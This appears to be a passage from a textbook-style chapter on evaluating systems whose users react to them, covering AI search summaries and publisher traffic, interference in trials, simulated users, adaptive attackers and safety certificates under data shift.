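Assigning people, rather than individual searches, to each condition gives their habits time to change. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, report a two-week trial with 1,065 Americans. For some participants, a browser extension removed the AI-written summaries that Google places among its results. On searches where a summary would have appeared, removing it raised clicks on ordinary results from 0.38 to 0.61 per search, which means the summaries cut these clicks by 38%.

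Because each person stayed in one group, Agarwal and Sen could also check whether people with summaries made up for this by searching more often, and found that they did not. Removing the summaries did not affect satisfaction with the search experience either. Most participants did not work out what the extension was doing, which matters because people may change their behaviour when they think they know what a system is measuring, as the listeners in the music-player experiment did.

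A third group was sent to Google's conversational AI search for every query. Many dropped out, and many installed other extensions to get around the change. Those who remained clicked on far fewer outside links, but they had in effect selected themselves, so Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory.

Even in a perfect trial of this kind, publishers still get their usual traffic from everyone outside the trial. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, whose work Agarwal and Sen discuss, instead studied the introduction of summaries across the United States by comparing traffic to English Wikipedia articles with traffic to the same articles in other languages. This comparison captures reactions to a nationwide change, but anything else that affected only the English articles at the time would distort it.

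Users in the same trial can also affect each other. Suppose 200 people want to rent 100 holiday flats, and a new app feature helps people book faster. If half of the people get the feature, that half might book 60 flats and the other half 40. The trial shows a gain of 50%, but once everyone has the feature, they still book 100 flats in total. A trial can also understate the benefit, as it would have in Google's rerouting trial, where the other drivers benefited too.

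Google's alternating days avoid this problem if traffic adjusts within a day, but slow reactions carry over from one block to the next. The table shows how much of the full effect an alternating trial would measure if, in the earlier model of slow reactions, people cover 10% of the remaining distance to their eventual behaviour each day.

| Schedule | Share of the full effect measured |
|---|---|
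| Switch every day | 5% |
| Switch every 30 days | 45% |
| Switch every 30 days, ignoring the first 20 days of each block | 86% |

With daily switching, people stay near the midpoint between the two responses. Longer blocks fix that but leave fewer comparisons. A year has only about 12 blocks of 30 days, and a new bridge or a hard winter could easily hide the effect of better advice.

### Simulated users and determined opponents

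Simulations avoid these delays and can repeat the same situation under different policies. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026) uses a simulated market with 128 users and 4,096 rounds to compare staying with one platform to choosing among several. The platforms' behaviour is fixed in some runs, and in others they learn with EXP3. When they learn, each of the two options has its own feedback history, so the platforms can adapt to that option. Reusing their behaviour from another run would hold fixed the reactions that the simulation is meant to include.

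A simulation cannot show that real people would react the same way. Language models are attractive substitutes for people because they are cheap and produce plausible behaviour, but in the congestion experiment they reacted to the warning quite differently. An operator who had tested the warning only on AI agents would have rejected it because of a problem that did not arise with people.

An opponent that optimises against the system tests how much damage is possible. The damage it causes is a lower bound on the worst case, because a stronger opponent might cause more. In security testing, language-model defences that looked strong against fixed attacks often did worse against attackers who adapted. The time span of a test also matters, because some threats build up over several sessions. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed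 116 papers and found no benchmark for such threats.

### Certificates under shift

Some AI systems act only when a prediction looks reliable and otherwise hand the case to a person. A safety certificate for such a system might state that at least 90% of its actions are correct. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a certificate can fail when the data change.

One of their tests uses requests to a virtual assistant, including some it cannot handle. These unsupported requests made up 6.25% of the evaluation data. When the researchers raised that share to 30%, the existing policy's precision (the percentage of its actions that were correct) fell to 75.3%, below the 90% target.

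Repairing the policy meant handling fewer requests. Reweighting the old data restored precision to 93.5% when the new mix was known exactly, but the assistant then acted on only 45.5% of requests. When the mix was estimated, the assistant acted on 68.7% of requests, but precision reached only 86.7%, below the target.

A second kind of shift was harder to repair. The researchers left the requests unchanged but turned some of the assistant's confident, correct answers into errors. Reweighting cannot help because the requests look the same as before. With a shift of 5%, new labels restored precision to 91.3%, but the share of requests handled fell to about half. With a shift of 10%, the procedure could not certify any policy.

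Monitoring was too slow to prevent harm. Within 2,000 probes, it detected a 2.5% shift of this second kind only 11.3% of the time. Small shifts are hard to detect in small samples. If the usual error rate is 5%, an increase of 2.5 percentage points adds two or three errors per 100 labelled cases, which is about as much as the number of errors varies by chance.

The researchers imposed all these shifts, so none of them is a reaction to the assistant. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) calls such shifts external. A similar shift could arise as a reaction, for instance if people sent an assistant more unsuitable requests because it had handled their earlier ones well. In that case, a new certificate might not last even if nothing else changed, because the repaired assistant acts on different requests and users may respond to that too.

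A designer could leave room for reactions by certifying the system to a stricter standard. Priye and colleagues consider a system with 50 groups of users and a true error rate of 5%. They calculate that the designer needs 450 examples from a group to have an 80% chance of certifying that the group's error rate is below 10%. Allowing 4 percentage points for reactions lowers the limit to 6%, and the same kind of calculation then gives roughly 8,000 examples per group.
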